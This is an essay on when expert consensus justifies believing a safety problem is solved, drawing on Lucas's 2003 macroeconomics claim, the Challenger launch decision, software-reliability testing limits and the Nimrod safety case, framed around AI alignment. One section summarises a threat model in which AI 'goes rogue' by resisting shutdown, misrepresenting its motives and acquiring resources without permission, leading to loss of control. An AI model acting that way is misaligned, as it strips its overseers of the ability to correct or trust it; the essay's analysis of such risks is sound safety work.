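# Expert consensus and evidence as signs that a safety problem is solved

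## Agreement and evidence as signs that a problem is solved

People who depend on a technology often need to know whether a hard problem behind it is solved, or whether a system is safe. They can look at the evidence, such as tests, measurements and proofs, or ask whether experts agree. Both usually lead to the same answer, because experts mostly form their views from the evidence. But scientific and engineering communities have at times agreed that a problem was solved, or a system safe, well before the evidence could show it. The question now matters in practice for artificial intelligence. Researchers disagree about how much progress they have made on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal from 2025, calls for a ban on AI far beyond human ability until there is broad scientific consensus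 that developers can build it safely.

### Depression prevention, 2003

In January 2003, for example, Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, said in his presidential address to the American Economic Association that macroeconomics had achieved its original purpose. The field began in the 1940s as a response to the Great Depression and was meant to prevent another one. Lucas said in the address, *Macroeconomic Priorities*, that the "central problem of depression prevention has been solved, for all practical purposes", and had been for decades.

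His evidence was the record of the United States since the Second World War. Production and consumption had been much steadier than between the wars, and Lucas gave part of the credit to the economists who had guided policy. He then asked how much of their consumption people would give up to be rid of all remaining fluctuation around the trend. Under standard assumptions about preferences, the share is

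λ = ½γσ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of consumption about its trend and γ measures how strongly people dislike risk. US data for 1947 to 2001 gave σ = 0.032. With γ = 1, λ comes to about 0.0005, or one-twentieth of one percent of consumption. With γ = 4, the top of the range Lucas gave for common use, it is still only about 0.2 percent. He concluded that better stabilisation policy had very little left to offer.

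The calculation covers only ordinary recessions, because σ is measured over 1947 to 2001, when no depression occurred. A small λ means that smoothing those recessions further is worth little, but it has no bearing on how likely a depression is. To judge that, Lucas relied on the half century without a depression and his view of why none had occurred.

Other economists had a more recent reason for confidence. Since the mid-1980s the standard deviation of quarterly output growth had fallen by half, and that of inflation by about two thirds. Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, reviewed three possible explanations in a speech (Bernanke (2004), in *The Great Moderation*): changes in the structure of the economy, such as better inventory management; better monetary policy, which was the explanation he favoured; and fewer and smaller shocks. He said that there was no consensus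 on the cause, and that the cause mattered because a calm that came from luck could end at any time. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?*, credited improved policy with 20 to 30 percent of the moderation and attributed the rest to various kinds of good luck. Economists thus agreed that the economy had become calmer, but they disagreed about the cause, which would determine whether the calm lasted.

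In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told a conference of central bankers at Jackson Hole that the calm in the financial system might be misleading. His argument (Rajan 2005, in *The Greenspan Era*) started from pay. A fund manager's income rises steeply with good returns and falls only mildly with bad ones, so the manager gains by taking risks that investors cannot see. The easiest to hide are tail risks, which pay well in most years and very rarely cause a disaster. For example, a manager can sell guarantees against a borrower's default and collect the premiums with no visible volatility until the borrower defaults. Managers also tend to buy the same assets, because they fear falling behind their rivals. A system full of such positions looks calm until it fails. As Rajan put it, "The absence of volatility does not imply the absence of risk".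 He also doubted that earlier shocks had been large enough, or in the right places, to test the system, since a fall in share prices may do less harm than a collapse of credit. He still rated the probability of a catastrophe as small.

Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, replied the same day. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, Kohn (2005) argued that new financial instruments had spread risk more widely and made institutions sturdier. He pointed to the Great Moderation, and to the years 2001 to 2003, when share prices fell steeply and defaults rose but credit kept flowing. These observations were real, but they came from the same quiet period whose meaning was in dispute, and Rajan's point was that a quiet period could not settle the matter. Kohn did grant that people might believe the economy more stable than it was, but other critics conceded less. Salon (2009), drawing on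 a *Wall Street Journal* article, recalled that they had attacked Rajan as an "antimarket Luddite" and that the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers had called him "misguided".

According to Federal Reserve History's *The Great Moderation*, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the recession after it broke the calm. During the crisis, a *Time* writer asked Lucas whether he had changed his mind. Lucas answered that the extent of the liquidity crisis had surprised him, and that he would have written the address differently had he foreseen it. A year after the worst of the crisis, he defended his profession in *In defence of the dismal science*, an article in *The Economist*. Lucas (2009) argued that no model will ever forecast a sudden fall in asset prices, because traders would act on a reliable forecast at once and prices would fall sooner. He wrote that economists had nevertheless known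 what to do. The Federal Reserve had pumped cash into the banks, whose reserves grew from $50 billion to about $800 billion by the end of 2008, and he said no responsible forecaster then expected a contraction like that of 1929–33.

This defence has some merit. The Great Depression did not return. The blog Conversable Economist (2014) reports that Jason Furman, chair of President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, found that short-term volatility still seemed lower than in earlier decades, even with the recession included. Read charitably, Lucas's 2003 claim was that a competent central bank can stop a financial crisis from becoming a depression, and events supported it. But his listeners would hardly have expected a problem solved "for many decades" to need an emergency rescue on that scale so soon. And if nobody can foresee a crisis, a long period without one is weak evidence that the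 danger has passed.

### Direct evidence, indirect evidence and consensus

Direct evidence means observations, tests or proofs that bear on a claim itself, such as Lucas's consumption figures or Rajan's data on the volatility of bank earnings. Indirect evidence is the fact that informed people believe the claim. It counts only to the extent that their belief follows the direct evidence.

Consensus is agreement on a claim by a large majority of those with relevant expertise, however they reached it. Its value as evidence depends greatly on the experts' independence, the degree to which they arrive at their views by separate routes and so avoid sharing errors. Experts can lose independence by relying on the same data. A thousand economists who have all studied the same twenty calm years know little more about the risk of a crisis than one economist who has studied them carefully. Shared loyalties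 can also reduce independence. Kay wrote in *The Map is Not the Territory* that, in the argument over budgets that followed the crash, each economist's position was entirely predictable from previous political allegiance. If he was right, the public learned nothing new from hearing one more economist from the same camp.

Premature closure is treating a question as settled, and ending the search for counter-evidence, before the evidence warrants it. Lucas's address fits the first part of this definition. The part about ending the search fits economics less well, because Rajan made his case at central banking's most prominent forum and Kohn gave him a reasoned answer. Premature closure is often partial in this way, in that people hear dissent but judge it by the standards of the established view.

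Sensible people rely on consensus as well as evidence, because hardly anyone can check a technical claim from the ground up. A finance minister cannot re-estimate a model of the business cycle, and neither can most economists outside that specialism. Lucas himself took a key number from two colleagues, Matthew Shapiro and Mark Watson, who had attributed at most 30 percent of the short-run variation in output to monetary and other demand shocks. He examined their method, called one part of it questionable, and used the result. Interpreting direct evidence also takes judgement. Rajan and Kohn both knew what had happened in the markets after 2000 but disagreed about whether it was a test.

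For most people, expert consensus is second-hand evidence, but it is often the best they can get. Anyone relying on it has reason to ask what the experts looked at and whether they would have noticed if the claim were false. In 2005, the economy would have produced much the same statistics with or without hidden tail risk, so economists would probably have been about as confident either way. Philosophers and statisticians have formal accounts of when agreement deserves trust, but asking these two questions is enough to identify many cases where it doesn't.

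How much evidence to demand also depends on how serious an error would be, an issue philosophers discuss as inductive risk. *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005), the written version of the Jackson Hole argument, contains a practical form of the idea. When a harm is large, even if improbable, precautions may be worth taking before the analysis is conclusive, especially if finishing it will take a long time.

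### What "solved" can mean for alignment

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. An automatic process adjusts a very large number of internal values until the model's outputs score well. Good scores show how the model behaves on the training tasks, but not how it will behave in new situations or with new powers. The problem gets worse when a system becomes more capable than the people overseeing it, because they may no longer be able to tell good work from work that only looks good.

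In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that an AI "goes rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown, misrepresenting its motives or acquiring resources without permission. Power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with quite different goals might all have a reason to act like this. In the extreme case, if this happened on a large enough scale and humans failed to correct it, rogue AIs would become the dominant actors on the planet, which Carlsmith calls a loss of control.

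Someone who says that alignment is solved could mean at least three things:

- Today's models do what their developers intend, at least in ordinary use. Tests and records of actual use bear on this directly.
- The problem is solvable in principle, so that some workable method exists whether or not anybody has found it. A researcher can believe this and also think that the field is nowhere near.
- The problem is solved for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No such system is available to test, and this is the version in which a mistake might be permanent.

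Experts may agree that current models behave well, or that a solution must exist, without agreeing that anyone could safely build a superintelligence. If a survey or public statement doesn't define "solved", the people who answer or sign it may have different claims in mind.

In Carlsmith's definition, which covers superintelligence, developers have solved alignment if they avoid a loss of control (Safety), gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI (Benefits), build superintelligent AI agents (Creation), and become able to safely draw out those agents' main beneficial capabilities (Elicitation). He distinguishes solving the problem from other acceptable outcomes. Humanity avoids the problem as long as nobody builds superintelligent agents, which he says is the case now. It handles the problem if such agents exist and remain under control, but people can safely use them only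 for limited work such as mathematical research. He would also give up some of the benefits if safety required it.

The definition is deliberately modest. Carlsmith lists several stricter standards and declines to require them:

- safety at all scales, meaning that developers could go on safely to the most powerful AI that is physically possible;
- fully competitive safety, meaning that they could do so while keeping pace with extremely incautious rivals;
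- permanent safety, with no loss of control ever afterwards;
- near-term safety, with none for the first few decades or so;
- complete alignment, an extreme degree of perfection in the AI's motives.

His reason is that people who had met the modest standard would have safe, superintelligent help with everything beyond it. The drawback is that one company could solve alignment by this standard while another company's rogue AI was already at large. A reader who hears that alignment is solved will probably assume something closer to permanent safety.

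Because the definition includes building superintelligent agents, nobody can have solved the problem before those agents exist. Any expert consensus before then is a forecast that a certain method will work on systems the experts have never observed. Lucas was in a better position because he had more than fifty years of data on the economy he was discussing.

### Choosing historical cases

History can show how experts come to agree too early, if they recorded their confidence at the time and the outcome later became clear. Several well-documented cases meet both conditions, including the Space Shuttle, the British Nimrod aircraft, the campaigns against smallpox and polio, and codes and machine-learning defences that specialists trusted because attacks on them had failed. Another is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about computation that an OpenAI model refuted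 in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. The smallpox campaign is the clear success among these cases.

Such a collection is biased towards failures, and adding more cases of the same kind would not fix that. Failures lead to inquiries, memoirs and lawsuits, while a correct consensus leaves almost no record, because nobody investigates a bridge that stands. Dissenters are also remembered selectively. Salon joked that Rajan had earned a chapter in the "Great Book of Economic Doomsayers Who Were Proved Right", but people who predicted disasters that never came are rarely remembered. The cases can show how a consensus goes wrong and what a careful observer might have noticed at the time, but not how often consensus goes wrong. To measure that, someone would have to collect experts' declarations of success as they were made, before anyone knew the outcome, and track what happened in every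 case.

Stories about overconfident experts are also popular enough that people invent them. Writers on medicine have long repeated that William Stewart, US Surgeon General in the late 1960s, declared it time to close the book on infectious disease, but researchers who looked for the original remark could not trace it to him. An untraceable quotation is not evidence of what the experts of a period believed. Lucas's sentence, however, is in print with its surrounding argument, so anyone can check that he was comparing the postwar decades with the interwar years and was not relying on the calm that began in the 1980s.

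## The Space Shuttle: what 24 safe flights could show

Lucas's half century without a depression is hard to turn into a probability because it is one long observation of one economy, whereas spaceflights are easier to count. By mid-January 1986, NASA had flown the Space Shuttle 24 times and brought every crew home. On 28 January, the orbiter Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the 25th flight, and all seven people aboard died.

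NASA flew only the first four missions as tests. After they ended in 1982, it began to speed up the launch schedule. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that an early plan had been for a mission a week, and that in 1985 NASA still projected 24 flights a year by 1990. It managed nine in 1985, and even that strained the system. By NASA's count, 117 crew members flew on the 20 operational missions before the accident. The Challenger crew included a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe.

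### Estimates from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates from people in the programme of the chance of losing a Shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

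The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had started from the record of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Leaving out the early failures of new designs, Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature rocket, and that special care over parts and inspection might lower it to a little under 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crews. They wrote in 1985 that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

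Engineers also disagreed among themselves about the chance of failure, even for the Shuttle's main engines alone. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated it at 1 in 10,000 and those at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center at 1 in 300, while an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Feynman made his own rough estimate from the test log. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and failed seriously about 16 times, only three of them in the second half of that time. If the next 250,000 seconds revealed just one more unknown fault, then at 500 seconds per flight the risk from such faults would be 1 in 500 per engine per flight.

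### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose that every flight has the same chance p of ending in a loss, independently of the others. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)²⁴. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which so good a record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The clean record was therefore compatible with a loss rate of almost 12 percent, or about one flight in nine. For long records, the upper bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of flights without a loss. To show a rate of 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, which would have taken about 33,000 years at nine flights a year.

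The same formula gives the chance of a clean record under each of the rival estimates.

| Loss rate per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |

Someone who in 1981 thought the engineers and the managers equally likely to be right had almost no reason to change their mind by the end of 1985. Both groups' figures made a run of safe flights likely, and the run was only about 1.3 times as likely on the managers' figure as on the engineers'. The loss of Challenger was much more informative, because it was a thousand times more likely on the engineers' figure than on the managers'.

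But 24 flights provide much more evidence than the number of losses. Feynman pointed out that if the real risk is not tiny, troubles and near failures will appear well before a disaster, as they had on the Shuttle's flights.

### How damage became acceptable

Each of the Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of steel cylinders. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the cylinders, behind a layer of putty meant to keep hot gas away. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and close it, with the second ring as a backup. According to the Commission's history of the joint, neither NASA nor the contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

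Engineers had doubts about the joint before the first flight. In 1977 Thiokol pressurised a booster case with water and found that the joint opened slightly under load when it should have closed. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol did not think the movement would cause serious trouble. NASA at first classified the joint as having a backup, the second ring. In December 1982, after further tests, Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal once pressure had built up, and reclassified the joint as a part whose single failure could destroy the vehicle. NASA's rules did not allow such a part, so officials signed a waiver. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol still relied on the second ring in most circumstances.

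Gas had already damaged a ring by then. After the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found 0.053 inches of erosion, but nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight. When erosion appeared again in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that it could never exceed 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches gone. Based on that margin of about 5 percent, NASA accepted erosion as a normal risk. In April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded by formally constraining further launches, then waived the constraint for six launches in a row.

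Officials also said that the joint had a safety factor of three, because erosion on one flight had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in a test. Feynman thought this was a misuse of the term. He wrote that a bridge has no safety factor if its ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through, because the beam was not designed to crack. No one understood why erosion varied so much from flight to flight. The formula for predicting it came from fitting a curve to scattered data, some of it twice the fitted value.

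One possible cause was cold. In January 1985, the coldest launch before Challenger's took place with the joints at 53°F (12°C), and soot got past two of the first rings. Thiokol later compressed O-rings between metal plates and moved the plates apart at about the speed of an opening joint. At 100°F the rubber kept contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test stopped after ten minutes.

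The flight record also suggested that cold made joint damage more likely, but on the eve of the launch the managers looked only at flights with damage, which had occurred at both low and moderate temperatures. The Commission included the undamaged flights as well. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in these joints, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be less than half a percent.

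Engineers raised the pressure of a pre-flight leak check in early 1984, which blew more holes in the putty, and all four cold flights came after that change. This complicates the comparison, but the pattern remains among the 15 flights after the change, with damage on all four cold flights and two of the 11 warmer ones. That would happen by chance about 1 percent of the time. The dividing line between cold and warm was chosen after the event, so these percentages are only a guide, but anyone with the list of flights could have calculated them.

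### A unanimous recommendation

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site would fall far below freezing overnight. That evening they argued by telephone against launching with the joints below 53°F. The Commission used testimony to reconstruct what followed.

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failed seal could kill a crew, presented much of the case. When the others asked him to put numbers on his concern, he said he couldn't. Someone pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that with a 53°F minimum the Shuttle might not fly until April. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation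 but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then asked Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended a launch.

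Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that its motors were ready. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The data were too thin to prove either case, so the outcome depended on which side had the burden of proof. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly at the hearings that nobody could have proved that all the seals would fail, because even on Challenger five of them held.

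The disagreement then became less visible at each stage. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's Shuttle projects, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Hardy testified that everyone had been free to do so. Boisjoly thought he had had his say and that the decision now belonged to management. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, argued for a delay during the break and again after the call, but this did not reopen the question. At five the next morning, Reinartz and Mulloy told Marshall's director that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the weather and that the issue was closed. The director understood this as "a unanimous position" between Thiokol and Marshall. The launch director and the two most senior Shuttle officials heard nothing about the argument. The joints were at about 31°F when Challenger lifted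 off.

By the time the recommendation reached the director, it combined the views of people who had examined the joint and opposed the launch with those of managers who had overruled them. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers were opposed. Relying on experts carries a general risk that an apparent agreement will leave out dissent, and here such an agreement formed within about twelve hours.

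### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the launch decision at length, called the underlying process the normalization of deviance. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, summarises this as people gradually redefining what had been anomalous as normal. An engineer finds unexpected damage, analyses it and judges it tolerable. The flight goes well, and the judgement becomes the baseline for the next, slightly worse case. Vaughan also described structural secrecy, in which the layers of an organisation keep information from the people who need it. In Vaughan's words, technical experts "defined risk away", and on this account a disaster can happen without anyone knowingly gambling with a crew.

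The erosion limits fit this description closely, but the evidence also supports a harsher reading. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view was that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. That is a charge of negligence, and an explanation based on shared habits can make it sound milder than it was. Several engineers had plainly not come to see erosion as normal. Robert Ebeling of Thiokol opened an October 1985 report on the seal work with the word "HELP!" and told colleagues that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the problem.

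Even the dissenters, however, had come to accept some of the risk. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying under normal circumstances, meaning within the range of earlier flights. In December 1985 McDonald signed a letter asking NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although the repair was unfinished. Vaughan's account seems right about how the standard slipped over four years, but pressure from a customer better explains the reversal on the night before the launch.

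Another difficulty is that complicated machines nearly always run with known anomalies, most of which never cause an accident. The concept is much more useful for describing how a disaster developed than for identifying which accepted anomaly will cause the next one.

### Columbia and the final record

NASA redesigned the joint, and the Shuttle flew 87 more missions safely. In February 2003 Columbia broke up over Texas on its way home, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) noted that foam may have come loose on every mission. Elsewhere in its report the Board described a "pattern of acceptance" in which NASA tolerated the problem without sufficient engineering justification.

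So NASA had fixed the seal but kept much of the reasoning that had let it fail. AP's *NASA culture at fault* reported that investigators concluded the agency's attitude to safety had improved little since 1986. The parallel is strong evidence for Vaughan's theory, but it isn't wholly independent, because Vaughan wrote most of the chapter that draws it.

The Shuttle retired in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 67. The 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 5 percent, which includes the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. If the managers' figure had been right, the probability of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. Near the end of the programme, NASA's own safety analysts reassessed the early missions and put the risk at roughly 1 in 10 per flight. If they were right, the first 24 crews were lucky, the engineers as well as the managers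 had been too optimistic, and the 12 percent bound was close to the actual risk.

### Why testing runs out

Some systems have to be far safer than the Shuttle's managers imagined theirs to be. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to confirm that level of safety by testing. Their example was a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for critical flight software. A system that just meets this requirement runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing, so testers running one copy would wait, on average, over a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years.

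Engineers had hoped to do better with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six test programs. For one of them, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The other programs would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, but the testing time is manageable for a slower system that testers can speed up. A program that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to process it in a test, would need only about 1.3 years.

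Redundancy does not fix the argument. If three teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote, the system is extremely reliable provided that the versions fail independently. But Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates. The Shuttle's second O-ring had a similar weakness, because the joint movement that strained the first ring also loosened the second.

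Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from the way debugging works. Frequent faults show up early and rare ones late, so each further gain takes more testing. In one command and control system, the testing time needed was 22 times the program's estimated average time to failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Better statistics would not help, because there is too little information. The targets are not absurd, because even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of one such failure over 30 years.

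Littlewood and Strigini added that test results carry over only if the tests resemble actual use. This limits what any service record can show, including the 30 years of flying by Britain's Nimrod aircraft. All 24 of the Shuttle's safe flights had taken off with their joints at 53°F or warmer, so the bound of 12 percent did not apply to a launch at 31°F. Combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, can justify more confidence than testing alone, but in their judgement not enough to reach the ultra-high levels.

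Feynman found that one part of the Shuttle programme, the flight software team, handled this well. The team checked each new line of code, then each module, then the whole. A separate group then tested the result as a sceptical customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as serious. Such errors had turned up only about six times. But managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the Shuttle's history.

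## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that assumed safety

When testing cannot show that a system is safe enough, engineers in many industries combine the test results with other evidence in a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as that the risk of fire in one compartment of an aircraft is acceptably low. The reasons given might be that fuel cannot reach a hot surface there, and that an extinguisher would put out the fire if it did. The evidence for each reason might include drawings, inspections, test results and records of leaks.

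Britain has required safety cases for nuclear plants since the 1960s, and extended the requirement to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Before the 1970s, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, British regulations mostly prescribed specific precautions. A safety case instead requires the operator to identify the dangers and show that it is controlling them. Independent assessors usually examine the argument, and a regulator can refuse permission to operate. But *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) points out that for military aircraft, the Ministry of Defence was customer, operator, owner and regulator at once.

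### How fuel could reach a hot pipe

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft developed from the Comet airliner. XV230 was the first to enter service with the Royal Air Force (RAF), in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 the aircraft was supporting ground troops in southern Afghanistan and had just refuelled in the air when the crew received a fire warning. They turned for Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the warning a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach.

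An RAF board of inquiry concluded that escaped fuel had ignited on a hot air duct in a bay beside one of the fuel tanks. The defence secretary then asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to find out why the hazard had existed for so long. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), traced it to three design changes over 20 years. In about 1969 the manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, fitted a cross-feed duct, which ran through the bottom of the bay, close to fuel pipes. According to a brief on the accident by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), the duct carried hot air from one engine to another so that crews could shut engines down and restart them in flight. In about 1979 British Aerospace added an air-conditioning unit that drew on the same duct, so the duct was now hot for much of a flight. In about 1989 the company fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air. During refuelling,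 a tank could now overflow through a valve just ahead of the bay.

Haddon-Cave judged that the fuel most likely came from an overflow, and next most likely from a leaking pipe coupling. If it was an overflow, the valve and the duct were working as designed, so counting broken parts would not have revealed the danger. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes the objection of BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, that the cause "will never finally be determined".

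There had been warnings. Nimrods had leaked fuel since the 1970s, and crews knew from experience that fuel could spill from the valve during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and enter through the joints. A 1998 report on the fleet warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and the growing demands of keeping an old aircraft flying. In November 2004 a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". According to *XV230 Chapter 13*, the part of the Review covering these years, managers did not monitor trends in leaks or analyse past duct failures.

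### The safety case of 2001 to 2005

When XV227's duct failed, the Nimrod's safety case was nearly complete. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases and the Ministry's Nimrod project team the third, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. The safety case was meant to find and control any hazard that could destroy an aircraft. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that competent work would have found the hazard that destroyed XV230 and prevented the loss.

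The Military Aviation Authority lists some of the errors that bear on the fire.

| Entry in the safety case | Actual state of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only during engine start | Crews routinely used it throughout a flight |
| Insulation kept the outside of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
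| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". The fire risk from the duct, Hazard H73, was both. Yet at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalled that the parties signed off the work during a PowerPoint session. QinetiQ approved it without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team then had to decide what to do about the outstanding hazards, and it rated H73 "Tolerable".

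### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave's explanation for much of this was an assumption shared by all three organisations, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. His findings suggest how the assumption turned a search for hazards into a search for supporting documents:

1. If everyone already knows that an aircraft is safe, the job is to write down why. The project team gave the management of the task to a relatively junior person, and none of the air or ground crew at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, took part.
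2. Someone who expects to find protections will tend to accept a record of them. Someone trying to work out how a fire could start would go and look for the extinguisher, and in this case would have found that there wasn't one.
3. An open hazard then looks like unfinished paperwork. Many of BAE's open entries carried only a vague recommendation for further work, and the project team cleared them afterwards as a matter of classification.
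4. Reviewers who share the assumption have little reason to read closely. Each organisation could also take comfort from the involvement of the other two.
5. The finished document appears to confirm the original belief. A reader who learns that the bay has a fire suppression system is less likely to ask about fire in the bay.

The flying record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Like the Shuttle's 24 safe flights, it could not rule out a rare disaster, and the RAF had already lost several Nimrods to other causes, including one that the crew ditched after a fire they could not put out. The earlier part of the 30 years also counted for less, because overflow during refuelling became a standing risk only with the 1989 equipment, and the RAF used the fleet much more heavily from the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

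But the mistaken belief explains only part of what Haddon-Cave found. Concealing open hazards from a customer is a different fault from complacency, and he described the work as a story of "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". He also blamed the Ministry's drive to cut its logistics organisation's costs by 20 percent in five years, which distracted senior people from airworthiness. The shared assumption best explains why no one outside BAE noticed how poor the work was.

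In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) warned of "false comfort in 'consensus'" and said he preferred to have a "Mr Awkward at the back of the room". The Nimrod's manufacturer, its operator and an independent adviser all approved its safety case. But the adviser had not read the reports and the operator had not checked them, so the three approvals provided little more evidence of safety than one would have.

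### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that people would think about managing risk and stop assuming safety. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand, and written by the armed services and their regulator rather than the manufacturer, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, was more critical of the method itself in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011).

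Leveson (2014) restated the argument in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on an engineers' mailing list. People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, a tendency called confirmation bias. Reviewers are prone to the same bias. They must also be able to judge whatever type of argument a company submits, and Leveson doubted that governments could hire enough people who could do this. By Leveson's figures, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. Leveson preferred detailed rules based on past accidents, as in civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records of any industry.

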